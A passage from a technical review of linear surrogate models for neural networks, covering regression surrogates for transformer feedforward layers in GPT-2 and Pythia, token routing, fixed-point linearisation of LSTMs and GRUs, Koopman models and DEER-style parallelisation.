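2. Fit a linear surrogate by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients. The penalty was small and kept the calculation numerically stable.
3. Put the surrogate in place of that one layer and measure the model's perplexity on other Wikipedia text.

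The table gives the increase in perplexity for the cheapest and most expensive layers. Layer numbers start at 0.

| Model | Layers tested | Cheapest | Most expensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 23 of 24 | 1.6% (layer 8) | 12.3% (layer 23) |
| GPT-2 Large | 36 of 36 | 0.38% (layer 5) | 3.7% (layer 31) |
| Pythia-160M | 5 of 12 | 8.6% (layer 5) | 117.9% (layer 2) |
| Pythia-410M | 6 of 24 | 3.1% (layer 12) | 28.6% (layer 6) |
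| Pythia-1B | 6 of 16 | 7.4% (layer 6) | 31.7% (layer 2) |
| Pythia-2.8B | 32 of 32 | 1.9% (layer 10) | 513.2% (layer 0) |

Replacing any single feedforward layer of GPT-2 Large with a linear surrogate raises perplexity by less than 4%. The same is true of each of layers 7 to 15 of Pythia-2.8B, but replacing its layer 0 raises perplexity from 17.7 to about 109. Balogh writes that every model has middle layers that can be replaced with an increase of less than 4%, but his results for Pythia-160M and Pythia-1B don't support this. These figures are for replacing one layer at a time. Replacing twelve layers of GPT-2 Medium together raised perplexity by 246% before any retraining.

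The fits may make the larger models look less linear than they are. A feedforward layer in Pythia-2.8B has 2,560 inputs. Under textbook assumptions, a linear regression with that many inputs, fitted to 10,000 examples, has about a third more squared error on new data than the best linear map.

If replacing a layer with a linear surrogate raises perplexity only slightly, the surrogate may reproduce the layer well, or the layer may contribute little. Removing the layer entirely and comparing the two perplexity increases can distinguish these cases. Balogh's paper doesn't report this comparison, although it says that a surrogate captures more than 96% of a middle layer's effect. That figure seems to come from perplexity increases below 4%. But if removing a layer raised perplexity by 4%, a surrogate that raised it by 2% would preserve only about half of the layer's benefit.

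In a follow-up by Balogh, *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, removing GPT-2 Small's last feedforward layer raised perplexity by 16.9%. If GPT-2 Medium's last feedforward layer matters about as much, the surrogate that replaced it and raised perplexity by 12.3% preserved only around a quarter of the layer's benefit.

### High R² and high cost

Whipp fitted least-squares surrogates to every feedforward layer of three small models and measured their R² on held-out tokens. The models were GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160m, which use GELU, and llama-160m, which uses SwiGLU.

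| Layer | GPT-2 Small | Pythia-160m | llama-160m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.996 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.37 |
| 6 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| 7 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| 8 | 0.22 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0.27 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| 11 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

Neighbouring layers can differ greatly in how linear they are, and the middle layers of GPT-2 Small are mostly nonlinear. Balogh believes that the middle layers of the larger GPT-2 models can be replaced with little loss of performance because they are nearly linear, but these findings make that explanation doubtful.

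The comparison with Pythia also shows that a higher R² does not guarantee a smaller increase in perplexity. Pythia's layers 0 and 10 have a higher R² than those of GPT-2 Small, but replacing them raised perplexity by 52 and 12 points, compared with 2.6 and 5.5 for GPT-2 Small. The most extreme case is layer 0 of llama-160m, where a surrogate with an R² of 0.96 added 76 points to a perplexity of about 41. Adding a small quadratic term reduced the increase to 43 points, although it raised R² by only 0.002. Quadratic terms can therefore be worth adding even when they hardly improve R².

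Whipp attributes the large drops in performance to the model's sensitivity to small errors in early layers. A surrogate can also have a high overall R² while predicting low-variance outputs poorly. Layer 2 of GPT-2 Small has an overall R² of 0.996, but its median R² over individual outputs is only 0.16, and a rank-1 surrogate achieves at least 90% of the overall score. Layer 0 of Pythia-160m has a lower overall R², 0.92, but its individual outputs are generally much closer to linear, with a median R² of 0.89.

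The fitting method also matters, because a poorly trained surrogate can make a nearly linear layer look strongly nonlinear. When Whipp trained a surrogate for layer 1 of GPT-2 Small by gradient descent, it reached an R² of only about 0.25 after 3,000 steps, compared with 0.95 for the exact solution. Gradient descent is slow here because the inputs vary far more in some directions than in others.

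Whipp and Balogh both measured Pythia-160m. They found similar increases for layer 2 (56 points and about 53, respectively) but very different ones for layer 0 (52 points and about 8). Whipp used short passages of 128 tokens, which may explain some of the difference, but neither study tested this.

Whipp concludes that training, not architecture, determines how linear a layer is. His results rule out the activation function as the main cause of the difference between GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160m, because both use GELU. But the models differ in other ways. For example, Pythia feeds the same state to attention and feedforward layers in parallel, whereas GPT-2 runs attention first, and Balogh suspects that this makes Pythia harder to linearize. Within the Pythia family, however, the hardest to linearize of the layers Balogh tested was layer 2, 6, 2 or 0, depending on the model's size. All four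 models share the same basic design, so design can't be the whole explanation. Training the same architecture several times from different random weights could separate the causes.

The pattern across layers seems stable across texts. Whipp repeated his measurements on *Moby-Dick* and a book of mathematical puzzles, and the R² values for each model's layers correlated at 0.95 to 0.99 with those from Wikipedia. He fitted new surrogates for each text, so this doesn't show that a surrogate fitted on one kind of text works on another.

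### Choosing between the surrogate and the full layer

If the surrogate is good enough for some tokens, a model could use it for those and keep the full layer for the rest. Balogh trained a router to make this choice. For each training token, he calculated δ, the model's loss with the surrogate minus its loss with the full layer. He labelled a token as suitable if its δ was at or below the median, and fitted a logistic regression to predict this label from the layer's input. He also tried larger routers, but none was consistently better.

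Balogh reports that in GPT-2, the routers sent 25–56% of tokens to the surrogate and increased perplexity by less than 1%. In GPT-2 Medium, however, the routers were barely better than chance at separating suitable tokens from unsuitable ones, with an AUC between 0.54 and 0.61 (chance is 0.5).

Balogh attributes most of the increase in perplexity to a few tokens. At layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium, the median δ was 0.003 and the 95th percentile was 0.45. The average δ is the increase in log-perplexity, so the worst 5% of tokens alone contribute at least 0.05 × 0.45 = 0.0225, or about a 2.3% increase in perplexity. Replacing this layer for all tokens raises perplexity by no more than about 2.5%, so the surrogate must do nearly as well as the full layer on average for the other 95%.

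An ideal router would therefore send 95% of tokens to the surrogate with almost no degradation. Balogh's training labels are poorly suited to finding the other 5%, because a median split gives the same label to a token with a δ of 0.004 and one with a δ of 4. Training the router to predict δ itself, or to recognise only the tokens with the largest δ, might work better.

The small increase in perplexity under routing is also less impressive than it sounds, because sending only some tokens to the surrogate should limit the increase even if they are chosen at random. If replacing a layer for every token raises perplexity by 2%, replacing it for a random 40% of tokens should raise it by about 0.8%. Replacing most middle layers of GPT-2 Medium for every token raises perplexity by about 2%, so the increase could be kept below 1% there without any router. Balogh reports no test with random routing,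 but its effect can be estimated from his figures for layer 0 of four models. The estimates below multiply the increase in log-perplexity from replacing the layer for every token by the share of tokens routed to the surrogate.

| Model | Surrogate for all tokens | Share routed | Estimated cost at random | Cost with router |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 1.77% | 53.5% | 0.9% | 0.43% |
| Pythia-160M | 16.9% | 18.0% | 2.9% | 1.57% |
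| Pythia-410M | 9.5% | 34.9% | 3.2% | 1.29% |
| Pythia-1B | 27.1% | 8.2% | 2.0% | 0.13% |

The routers degrade performance roughly half as much as random choice would in three of the models, and far less in Pythia-1B, so they seem to help. But the estimates for random choice could be too high. Later attention layers carry one token's error to the tokens after it, so sending fewer tokens to the surrogate also reduces the disturbance to the others. Measuring how much the routers help would require a run with random routing.

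Such tests have had mixed results in other models. *Self-Routing* (2026) found that random routing performed substantially worse than learned routing in language models that divide tokens among several feedforward layers. *Less Tokens, Better Forecasts* (2026) found that random token selection gave slightly more accurate forecasts than a learned selector in a weather model whose middle blocks process only some of its tokens.

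Perplexity was lower with a router than in the original model at 4 of the 23 layers tested in GPT-2 Medium and 11 of the 36 in GPT-2 Large. Balogh concludes that the full layers were overfitting. However, the largest improvement in GPT-2 Medium was only 0.10%, measured on 12,000 test tokens with the best of four routers. If δ has a standard deviation of about 0.2, chance would produce differences of around 0.1%. The largest improvement in GPT-2 Large, 0.25%, is harder to attribute to chance, though it is the best result from 36 layers.

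A surrogate needs about an eighth of the full layer's computation. Routing 40% of tokens to surrogates therefore saves about 35% of the feedforward computation, or 21% of the model's total by Balogh's estimate. He didn't measure speed, and he gives no perplexity for GPT-2 Medium with routers active in all 23 layers. The model also needs more memory, because it keeps the full layers as well as the surrogates. Balogh counts the routers as 0.03% of the model's parameters. That figure excludes the surrogates, which add about 24 million weights, or 7%, in 23 layers of GPT-2 Medium.

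### Whether some words always need the full layer

A fixed list of words that need the full layer would be a poor substitute for a router, because words that need it in one text often don't in another. For layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium, Balogh listed the 221 tokens that appeared at least ten times and had an average δ above 0.05, then measured the same tokens in other texts. Of the 149 he found in other Wikipedia articles, 47 still met the threshold and 40 had a negative average, meaning that the surrogate did better than the full layer. The correlation between a token's average δ in the original sample and in the other articles was 0.041. Between the original sample and LAMBADA, a collection of passages from fiction, it was −0.062.

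Balogh concludes that the need for nonlinearity depends on context and not on the word. The lists are clearly useless, but this conclusion goes too far. If a token occurs ten times, a single occurrence with a δ of 0.5 is enough to bring its average δ to 0.05. About one occurrence in twenty has a δ that large, so many tokens probably got onto the list by chance, and chance results don't repeat in new text. A fairer test would use only tokens with hundreds of occurrences in both texts.

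His other results suggest that the word does matter a little. He trained one router on the token's embedding alone and another on the rest of the layer's input, which comes from context. At layer 12, their AUCs were 0.568 and 0.575, compared with 0.579 for a router with the full input. Context had a clearer advantage only at layer 23, where the AUCs were 0.567 and 0.605. All these routers were weak, so most of what determines δ remains unexplained.

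In GPT-2 Small, Balogh's follow-up found a stronger signal in the neurons of the last feedforward layer. Removing the layer raised perplexity by 10.1% on tokens where seven particular neurons were all active, and by 43.3% where none were. The difference shows where the model depends most on the layer, but not where a linear surrogate could replace it. The pattern did not appear in GPT-2 Medium or GPT-2 Large.

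### Gated and larger models

Neither GPT-2 nor Pythia has the gated layers used in most current language models. Balogh expects feedforward layers to be nearly linear partly because bilinear layers perform well, but bilinear layers are quadratic. *Why Geometric Continuity Emerges in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports that training a small Llama-style model without the activation function hardly changed its perplexity, because the multiplication and the normalisation kept the model nonlinear. In Schug (2026), *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, activation functions made the model worse when a router already chose a few linear neurons for each token, since that choice is itself nonlinear.

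There are few direct measurements of gated layers. Of Whipp's three small models, llama-160m had the lowest median R², at 0.50. He also tested two layers of TinyLlama-1.1B, where R² was only 0.04 to 0.07. Replacing one of these layers raised perplexity from 19.8 by 2.9 to 5.1 points (15% to 26%).

The TinyLlama results probably understate how linear the model's layers are. On new tokens, the surrogate predicted more than half of the outputs less accurately than a constant would have. A least-squares surrogate can't do worse than a constant on the tokens used to fit it, so either it overfitted or the new text was unlike its calibration data. Whipp's usual 15,000 to 30,000 tokens may be too few for layers with 2,048 inputs. He treats the results as only a rough indication.

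*Informed Routing in LLMs* (Han, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tested routing on larger gated models, Llama 3.1-8B and Llama 3.2-3B. Each attention and feedforward layer was given a surrogate of rank 100, which in the 8B model compresses 4,096 inputs to 100 numbers before producing the output. Routers chose between the surrogate and the full layer for each token. The table compares the 8B model's perplexity before any fine-tuning under this method and under one that skips layers instead of approximating them.

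| Share of layer computations replaced | Skip | Linear surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.33 | 7.33 |
| 25% | 20.76 | 9.43 |
| 40% | 53.94 | 13.87 |

The surrogates preserved much of what skipping lost, so many of the updates in these models have a useful linear part. Balogh's tests didn't compare surrogates with skipping. This comparison is imperfect, though, because each method trained its own routers, so the two didn't replace the same computations. A perplexity of 9.43 is also still 29% above the original, and the routers left most feedforward computations in place. When 25% of all computations were replaced, attention accounted for 71.4% of the replacements, so only about 14% of the feedforward computations used a surrogate. The low rank probably also made the surrogates less accurate than the best linear maps.

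Replacing the nonlinearity for every token can be far more damaging. *Accelerating Large Language Models through Partially Linear Feed-Forward Network* (2025) reports that Falcon-7B's accuracy on LAMBADA fell from 75% to 0 when GELU in its feedforward layers was replaced with a line fitted to GELU's recorded inputs and outputs. Falcon-7B uses GELU without a gated linear unit. A line fitted to the activation function is cruder than a surrogate fitted to the whole layer, because fitting the whole layer allows every coefficient to be adjusted to reduce the error in the layer's output.

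## Linear models of recurrent networks with gates

At each step of a sequence, a recurrent network applies the same function to its previous hidden state and the next input, hₜ = F(hₜ₋₁, xₜ). To follow the network through a long text, a linear surrogate for F must be applied hundreds of times in a row, so its free-running error can matter more than its one-step error. The most common recurrent networks, the LSTM and the GRU, also have gates that depend on the state, so the same word can have a different effect each time it appears.

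### What the gates do

An LSTM keeps two vectors. The cell state c is its long-term store, and the hidden state h is what the other layers receive. Can, Krishnamurthy and Schwab (2020), in *Gating creates slow modes and controls phase-space complexity in GRUs and LSTMs*, give the equations in this form:

- forget gate: fₜ = σ(U_f hₜ₋₁ + W_f xₜ + b_f)
- input gate: iₜ = σ(U_i hₜ₋₁ + W_i xₜ + b_i)
- output gate: oₜ = σ(U_o hₜ₋₁ + W_o xₜ + b_o)
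- candidate: gₜ = tanh(U_g hₜ₋₁ + W_g xₜ + b_g)
- cell state: cₜ = fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ gₜ
- hidden state: hₜ = oₜ ⊙ tanh(cₜ)

Every gate entry lies between 0 and 1. The forget gate sets how much of the old cell state is kept, the input gate sets how much of the candidate is added, and the output gate sets how much of the cell state reaches the rest of the network.

A GRU has one state vector and two gates:

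- update gate: zₜ = σ(U_z hₜ₋₁ + W_z xₜ + b_z)
- reset gate: rₜ = σ(U_r hₜ₋₁ + W_r xₜ + b_r)
- candidate: gₜ = tanh(U_g(rₜ ⊙ hₜ₋₁) + W_g xₜ + b_g)
- hidden state: hₜ = zₜ ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + (1 − zₜ) ⊙ gₜ

The update gate splits the new state between the old state and the candidate, and the reset gate sets how much of the old state goes into the candidate. (Some papers swap the roles of z and 1 − z.)

If we freeze the gates at their values for one sequence and start from an empty cell state, the LSTM's cell state after T steps is a weighted sum of all the candidates so far:

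c_T = Σₜ (f_T ⊙ … ⊙ fₜ₊₁) ⊙ iₜ ⊙ gₜ

Each candidate's weight is its input gate times all later forget gates. With a forget gate of 0.9 at every step, a candidate keeps 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35 of its initial weight after ten steps and 0.005 after fifty. With a forget gate of 0.99, it keeps 0.61 after fifty.

The GRU's state is a similar sum with zₜ as the forget gate and 1 − zₜ as the input gate, which makes it a moving average. *Combining Recurrent, Convolutional, and Continuous-time Models with Linear State-Space Layers* (Gu, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) shows that this kind of gate acts as a step size. Each update is one step of a numerical simulation of dh/dt = −h + g, and the network computes a new step size for each update. An update gate of 0.9 corresponds to a step size of 0.11.

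Like Golden's frozen maps, the weighted sum is exact on the sequence that produced the gate values, and it would be equally exact for an untrained network. It doesn't isolate each input's contribution, because each candidate depends on the previous hidden state, so a word can affect the final state through later candidates as well as its own.

### The response of the gates

The full Jacobian also includes how the gates react to a change in the state. Can and colleagues derive it for the GRU:

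J = Z + (I − Z)G′U_g(R + HR′U_r) + (H − G)Z′U_z

Z, R, G and H are diagonal matrices that hold the update gate, the reset gate, the candidate and the previous state, and a prime marks the derivative of the sigmoid or tanh. Freezing the gates leaves only Z + (I − Z)G′U_gR and drops the terms with R′ and Z′, which describe how the reset and update gates respond.

The missing terms can be larger than the terms the frozen map keeps. Take a single unit with a state of 0.8, an update gate of 0.5, a weight of 4 from the state to that gate, and a candidate that always equals −0.5. The next state is 0.5·0.8 − 0.5·0.5 = 0.15. If we raise the state by 0.01 to 0.81, the gate rises to 0.51 and the next state is 0.168. The frozen map predicts a rise of 0.005, half the initial change, but the true rise is 0.018, nearly twice the initial change.

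The error is smaller where the network is nearly at rest. Since z′ = z(1 − z), the factor (H − G)Z′ equals −zₜ ⊙ (hₜ − hₜ₋₁), so the update gate's response is proportional to how far the state moves in that step. This response vanishes when the state stops moving, but the reset gate's response generally does not.

### Linearising around fixed points

Researchers who want one linear map for many inputs often choose a state at which the network is at rest. A fixed point is a state h* that the network maps to itself when its input stays constant, usually at zero. Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021), in *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*, credit Sussillo and Barak with the standard procedure:

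1. Start from a state that the network visits on real data, and adjust it by gradient descent to minimize the squared step ‖h − F(h, 0)‖². Repeat from many starting states, and keep every result whose step is close enough to zero.
2. Compute two Jacobians at each fixed point, J_rec with respect to the state and J_inp with respect to the input. Near the fixed point, hₜ − h* ≈ J_rec(hₜ₋₁ − h*) + J_inp xₜ.
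3. Find the eigenvalues λ of J_rec with their right eigenvectors r and left eigenvectors ℓ.

In this linear system, an input x changes the state k steps later by

Σ λᵏ r (ℓ·J_inp x)

where the sum runs over the eigenvalues. The left eigenvector picks out the part of the input that enters a given mode, the right eigenvector is the direction in which the state holds it, and the eigenvalue sets how long it lasts. A mode decays with a time constant of 1/|ln|λ||, which is 9.5 steps for an eigenvalue of 0.9 and 1,000 steps for 0.999.

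A GRU can have long time constants before any training, so a long time constant doesn't show that the network has learned to remember anything. For large GRUs with random weights and a fixed point at zero, Can and colleagues proved that the eigenvalues fill a disc centred on z with radius (1 − z)ra, where a is the scale of the recurrent weights. If z = 0.99 and ra = 0.5, every mode has a time constant between 66 and 200 steps.

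The theory also has a gap. The Hartman–Grobman theorem guarantees that a system and its linearisation behave alike near a fixed point, but only if no eigenvalue has a magnitude of exactly 1. Networks that store information for a long time have eigenvalues very close to 1. Smith and colleagues say this hasn't seemed to cause major problems in practice.

### Sentiment classification

*Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues, 2019) applies this procedure to networks that classify reviews as positive or negative. The networks are LSTMs, GRUs, a simpler gated network and an ungated one, trained on three datasets. The main example is an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews.

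Two or three directions accounted for about 90% of the variance in the LSTM's states. The researchers found about 500 approximate fixed points along a single curve, which ran in the direction that the output layer uses to score sentiment. At each fixed point, nearly all modes decayed quickly, but the slowest lasted about 1,000 words and the next two about 100. An average review has about 175 words, so only a few modes could carry information from its beginning to its end.

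Positive words pushed the state one way along the curve, negative words pushed it the other way, and neutral words hardly moved it. Between positive or negative words, the state stayed roughly where it was. This arrangement is called a line attractor. In effect, the network kept a running count of positive and negative words. The same mechanism appeared in nearly all the other networks, although one ungated network also had an unstable oscillation.

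Counting explains only part of what these networks do. On Yelp, a classifier that ignores word order scored 93.4%, against 95.1% for the LSTM and 95.8% for the GRU. Maheswaranathan and colleagues suspect that the gated networks also detect negations such as "not bad", which their linear account leaves out. On the IMDB film reviews, however, the classifier that ignores word order beat all four recurrent networks.

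The researchers linearised the network at the fixed point nearest to each state and found a one-step error of about 10% of the state vector's length. As with transformer blocks, copying the previous state would give about the same error if the state typically moves by 10% of its length per step.

When they ran the linearised system freely, its states drifted away from the LSTM's and its classifications were much worse. Part of the reason may be the slow mode that lets the LSTM retain a word from the start of a review. This mode has a time constant of 1,000 steps, so an error along its direction hardly fades. If the surrogate makes the same small error at each of 175 words, the total is about 160 times the error at one word. Independent random errors would still add up to about 12 times the error at one word.

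A linear recurrent model trained directly on the reviews was only about 3% less accurate than the LSTM. Linear dynamics are therefore enough to achieve most of the LSTM's accuracy, and the linearised LSTM failed because its approximation errors accumulated. The directly trained model isn't a surrogate for the LSTM, though, because it wasn't trained to match the LSTM's states.

### Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems

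Smith and colleagues tried to build a surrogate that can run freely. A switching linear dynamical system has several linear maps and changes between them over time. In their version, the Jacobian switching linear dynamical system (JSLDS), each map is a linearisation of the recurrent network, and a second network chooses where to linearise. This expansion network has two layers. It receives the surrogate's previous state aₜ₋₁ and returns an expansion point eₜ, which should lie near a fixed point. The surrogate then computes

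aₜ = eₜ + J_rec(eₜ)(aₜ₋₁ − eₜ) + J_inp(eₜ)(uₜ − u*)

where uₜ is the input and u* is a reference input, such as zero. Each step is linear once eₜ is fixed, but eₜ depends nonlinearly on the state, so the system as a whole is nonlinear.

The researchers trained the recurrent network and the expansion network together. Their loss is a weighted sum of four terms:

- the recurrent network's error on the task
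- the surrogate's error on the same task
- Σ‖eₜ − F(eₜ, u*)‖², which pushes the expansion points towards fixed points
- Σ‖aₜ − hₜ‖², which pushes the states of the surrogate and the recurrent network together

They compared the result with ordinary fixed-point linearisation on two artificial tasks. In the first, a GRU had to remember the last nonzero value on each of three channels. In the second, an ungated network received two noisy signals and had to add up whichever one a context input selected. The table gives the error relative to the length of the true state, averaged over ten training runs.

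| Task | Fixed-point linearisation, one step at a time | JSLDS, running freely |
|---|---|---|
| Three-channel memory | 0.290 | 0.036 |
| Context-dependent sum | 0.385 | 0.009 |

The JSLDS had much the smaller error even though running freely is the harder test.

But the two columns describe different recurrent networks. The ordinary method linearised a network trained only on the task, while the JSLDS tracked one that was also trained to be easy to approximate. On the memory task, joint training clearly changed the network. Its eight fixed points, one for each combination of three stored values, were arranged differently from the ordinary GRU's. When Smith and colleagues started joint training from the weights of a trained GRU, the fixed points moved to the new arrangement. On the context task, they saw no dramatic change.

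Joint training is therefore a way to obtain an explainable network, but the explanation may not hold for an existing network. Training the expansion network while holding the recurrent network's weights constant would show how much of the improvement comes from better expansion points.

Smith and colleagues also put the JSLDS inside LFADS, a model that infers hidden dynamics from recordings of brain activity. The data came from 202 neurons in a monkey making reaching movements. The surrogate used essentially the same linear map at every time step of every trial, so one linear system was enough for these movements, though not for the reviews. The map's main frequencies closely matched those from an established method for finding rotations in neural data.

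### Regression onto recurrent states

Another approach uses linear regression to predict the states directly from the inputs, without modeling the dynamics. Maree and Omlin (2021), in *Understanding Spending Behavior*, did this for an LSTM with three units. The LSTM predicted five personality traits from six years of spending in 97 categories by about 26,000 bank customers. Each customer's spending history produced a path through the three-dimensional state space.

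The researchers described each path's direction with two angles and fitted a linear regression to predict those angles from the customer's total spending in each category. The linear regression reached an R² of 0.78 on unseen customers, and a polynomial regression reached 0.79. They concluded that the surrogate matches the LSTM "with high fidelity".

That is generous, since the regression misses 22% of the variance in the angles and doesn't predict how far or how fast the state moves. A mostly linear fit is also unsurprising, because the personality scores used for training were themselves linear functions of spending, with published coefficients, and the regression's coefficients correlated strongly with those. Adding polynomial terms barely improved the fit, so much of the remaining variance may depend on the order of the years, which is lost in the totals.

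Maree and Omlin also looked for attractors by feeding the LSTM each customer's average spending as a constant input for 100 steps. They report line attractors for three traits and point attractors for the other two. These lines may differ from the one in the sentiment study, where all the fixed points share the same input. Here the input differed between customers, so a line of final states could be one fixed point per customer.

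### Koopman models

A Koopman model uses quantities that change linearly even though the state doesn't. For example, a system that replaces h₁ with 0.9h₁ and h₂ with 0.5h₂ + h₁² at each step is nonlinear because of the square. If we add s = h₁² as a third variable, s becomes 0.81s at each step and h₂ becomes 0.5h₂ + s. The three variables then follow a linear system exactly, for any number of steps.

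The general form of this idea is the Koopman operator, which takes a function g of the state and returns g(F(h)), its value one step later. The operator is linear in g for any F, but it usually acts on infinitely many functions, so practical models use a finite list of functions and a matrix fitted to them. *Generalization Analysis and Method for Domain Generalization* (2026) notes that the operator captures a system's complete behaviour only if the set of functions is rich enough. The theory originally covered systems without inputs, so the paper uses a definition extended to systems with inputs, such as recurrent networks.

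A finite Koopman model has particular trouble with networks like the three-channel memory because its long-run predictions, if they stay bounded, vary continuously with the starting state, while the network's final state jumps from one fixed point to another at a boundary. *Finding separatrices of dynamical flows with Deep Koopman Eigenfunctions* (2025) uses the Koopman operator's eigenfunctions to locate such boundaries, which no linearisation around a single fixed point can describe. It cites a 2023 paper by Naiman and Azencot on analyzing sequence networks with operator theory.

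Other researchers train a Koopman model from the start instead of fitting one to an existing network. *SKOLR* (2025) presents a linear recurrent network for forecasting whose weight matrices act as the Koopman operator. All of its eigenvalues have magnitudes below 1, which the paper cites as some reassurance that errors will fade instead of accumulating. Stored information also fades, and in one branch of the model, where the eigenvalues cluster around a magnitude of 0.4, it does so with a time constant of about one step.

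### Networks designed with a linear surrogate

Martin and Cundy (2017), in *Parallelizing Linear Recurrent Neural Nets Over Sequence Length*, use the term "linear surrogate RNN" for something that is not a surrogate in the sense used elsewhere here. They noted that an LSTM's cell state depends linearly on the previous cell state, but its gates and candidate depend nonlinearly on the previous hidden state. They replaced that hidden state with a new vector h̃, which follows a linear recurrence:

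h̃ₜ = sₜ ⊙ h̃ₜ₋₁ + (1 − sₜ) ⊙ jₜ

Both jₜ and the gate sₜ depend only on the current input. The researchers then trained this new network from scratch. Its vector h̃ replaces part of the LSTM's design and doesn't reproduce the states of any trained LSTM.

Martin and Cundy used linear steps to speed up training. A chain of T linear steps is a product of matrices, and grouping the factors differently doesn't change the result, so many processors can multiply different parts of the chain at once and combine them in about log₂T rounds instead of T. This method, the parallel scan, made training up to nine times faster for some existing linear designs and let Martin and Cundy train their network on sequences of about a million steps.

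### Relinearising until the states are exact

Ordinary LSTMs and GRUs can use the parallel scan too, if one linearises them repeatedly. Lim, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Parallelizing non-linear sequential models over the sequence length*, introduced a method called DEER that does this:

1. Guess the state at every time step, for example all zeros.
2. Linearise the network at every guessed state.
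3. Solve the resulting linear system with a parallel scan to get a new set of states: hₜ(new) = F(hₜ₋₁(old), xₜ) + Jₜ·(hₜ₋₁(new) − hₜ₋₁(old)).
4. Repeat from step 2 until the states stop changing.

This is Newton's method applied to the whole sequence at once. The table shows it for hₜ = tanh(hₜ₋₁ + 0.5), with h₀ = 0 and an initial guess of zero for every later state.

| | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | h₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
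| First pass | 0.462 | 0.826 | 1.111 | 1.336 |
| Second pass | 0.462 | 0.745 | 0.848 | 0.885 |
| Third pass | 0.462 | 0.745 | 0.847 | 0.873 |
| True states | 0.462 | 0.745 | 0.847 | 0.873 |

The first pass is an ordinary linear surrogate run on its own predictions, and by the third step it predicts states outside the range of tanh. Later passes correct these predictions. On an untrained 32-unit GRU run for 10,000 steps, Lim and colleagues recovered the usual outputs to within rounding error.

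The number of passes needed to recover the exact states shows how well the linear maps describe the network. Recovery alone is little evidence of the maps' quality. Gonzalez, Warrington and colleagues (2024) proved in *Towards Scalable and Stable Parallelization of Nonlinear RNNs* that each pass makes at least one more state exact, so T passes always suffice in exact arithmetic. The proof still works if one replaces the Jacobians with any other finite matrices. Even zero matrices would work, since each pass would then apply the true network once more to every state.

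The number of passes DEER needs depends mainly on whether small disturbances grow or shrink. Gonzalez, Kozachkov and colleagues (2025), in *Predictability Enables Parallelization of Nonlinear State Space Models*, measured this with the largest Lyapunov exponent, the average change per step in the logarithm of a disturbance's size. In a family of recurrent networks, the number of passes rose sharply as the exponent went from negative to positive. They saw the same contrast in physical systems. DEER needed 30,000 passes for 30,000 steps of the Lorenz equations, a standard example of chaos, but only three for a stable system that reconstructs the Lorenz state from partial measurements.

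If the exponent is negative and errors don't first grow with the length of the sequence, the number of passes rises only with log T. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that one can therefore interpret a stable recurrent network as a short stack of linear systems with nonlinearities between them. However, each linear system takes its matrices from the previous pass, so a stack describes how the network processes only one sequence.

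DEER can work less well on trained networks than on untrained ones. In the 2024 study, it became numerically unstable on a three-unit GRU that had learned to generate a noisy sine wave. DEER took 1,225 milliseconds, compared with 96 milliseconds for running the GRU normally. A version that limits the size of each correction and keeps only the diagonal of each Jacobian took 221 milliseconds. *Parallel-in-Time Training of Recurrent Neural Networks for Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* (2026) reports a related problem, in which the Jacobians diverge when a network has to generate the trajectories of unstable systems.

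The amount of computation is another limit, because the scan multiplies full matrices and its work grows with the cube of the number of units. Lim and colleagues measured a speedup of more than 500 times for one unit and a million steps, but only about 25% with 64 units. Keeping only the diagonals greatly reduces the computation in each pass but increases the number of passes. *Unifying Optimization and Dynamics to Parallelize Sequential Computation* (2026) reports that the running time of both versions often grows in proportion to the sequence length in practice, though both are still faster than stepping through the sequence.

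Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *ParaRNN*, avoided the heavy computation by restricting the recurrent weights of an LSTM and a GRU to diagonal matrices, so that each unit's gates and candidate depend on that unit's own past but not on the other units'. Three passes were then enough in every case they tried, and they trained language models with about 7 billion parameters. The perplexities were 9.16 for the LSTM and 9.19 for the GRU, between those of a transformer (9.55) and Mamba2 (8.62), a model whose recurrence is linear in its state.

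A single linear recurrence can't always replace these networks, even though three linear passes reproduce their states. Danieli and colleagues tested single layers on parity, the task of determining whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of ones. The modified LSTM and GRU both scored 100%, while Mamba2, which uses a linear recurrence, scored 51%, about chance.

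## Linear models of how a change travels through the layers

Researchers who linearise a recurrent network follow it through time. The same method works through depth, with each block of a transformer in place of a time step. Suppose a prompt produces the states h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on, and someone adds a small vector δ to one of them. Each later block then multiplies this deviation by its Jacobian at the state the prompt produced there:

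δₗ₊₁ ≈ Jₗδₗ

After three blocks, the deviation is about J₂J₁J₀δ₀. Here Jₗ is the ordinary Jacobian, not the detached one, which holds the gates fixed. The model predicts only deviations, so the states still have to come from the network.

Each state in GPT-2 Large has 1,280 numbers, so each block's Jacobian has 1.6 million entries, and these entries change with the prompt. To shrink the linear model, one can choose d perpendicular directions at each depth, put them in the columns of a matrix Pₗ, and track only the deviation's components along them, r = Pₗᵀδ. The d × d matrix Pₗ₊₁ᵀJₗPₗ then replaces each block's Jacobian Jₗ.

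The projection discards any part of the deviation that leaves the chosen directions. For example, suppose a state has two entries and passes through two blocks. The first block adds half of the first entry to the second, and the second block adds half of the second entry to the first. A deviation of (1, 0) becomes (1, 0.5) and then (1.25, 0.5). A model that follows only the first entry predicts a final value of 1 for that entry, because it drops the 0.5 before the second block can add half of it to the first entry. If the model instead follows the direction (1, 0.5) between the blocks, it predicts the correct value, 1.25, and still uses one number per layer. A few well-chosen directions can therefore give more accurate predictions than many poorly chosen ones.

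### Layer gains in GPT-2

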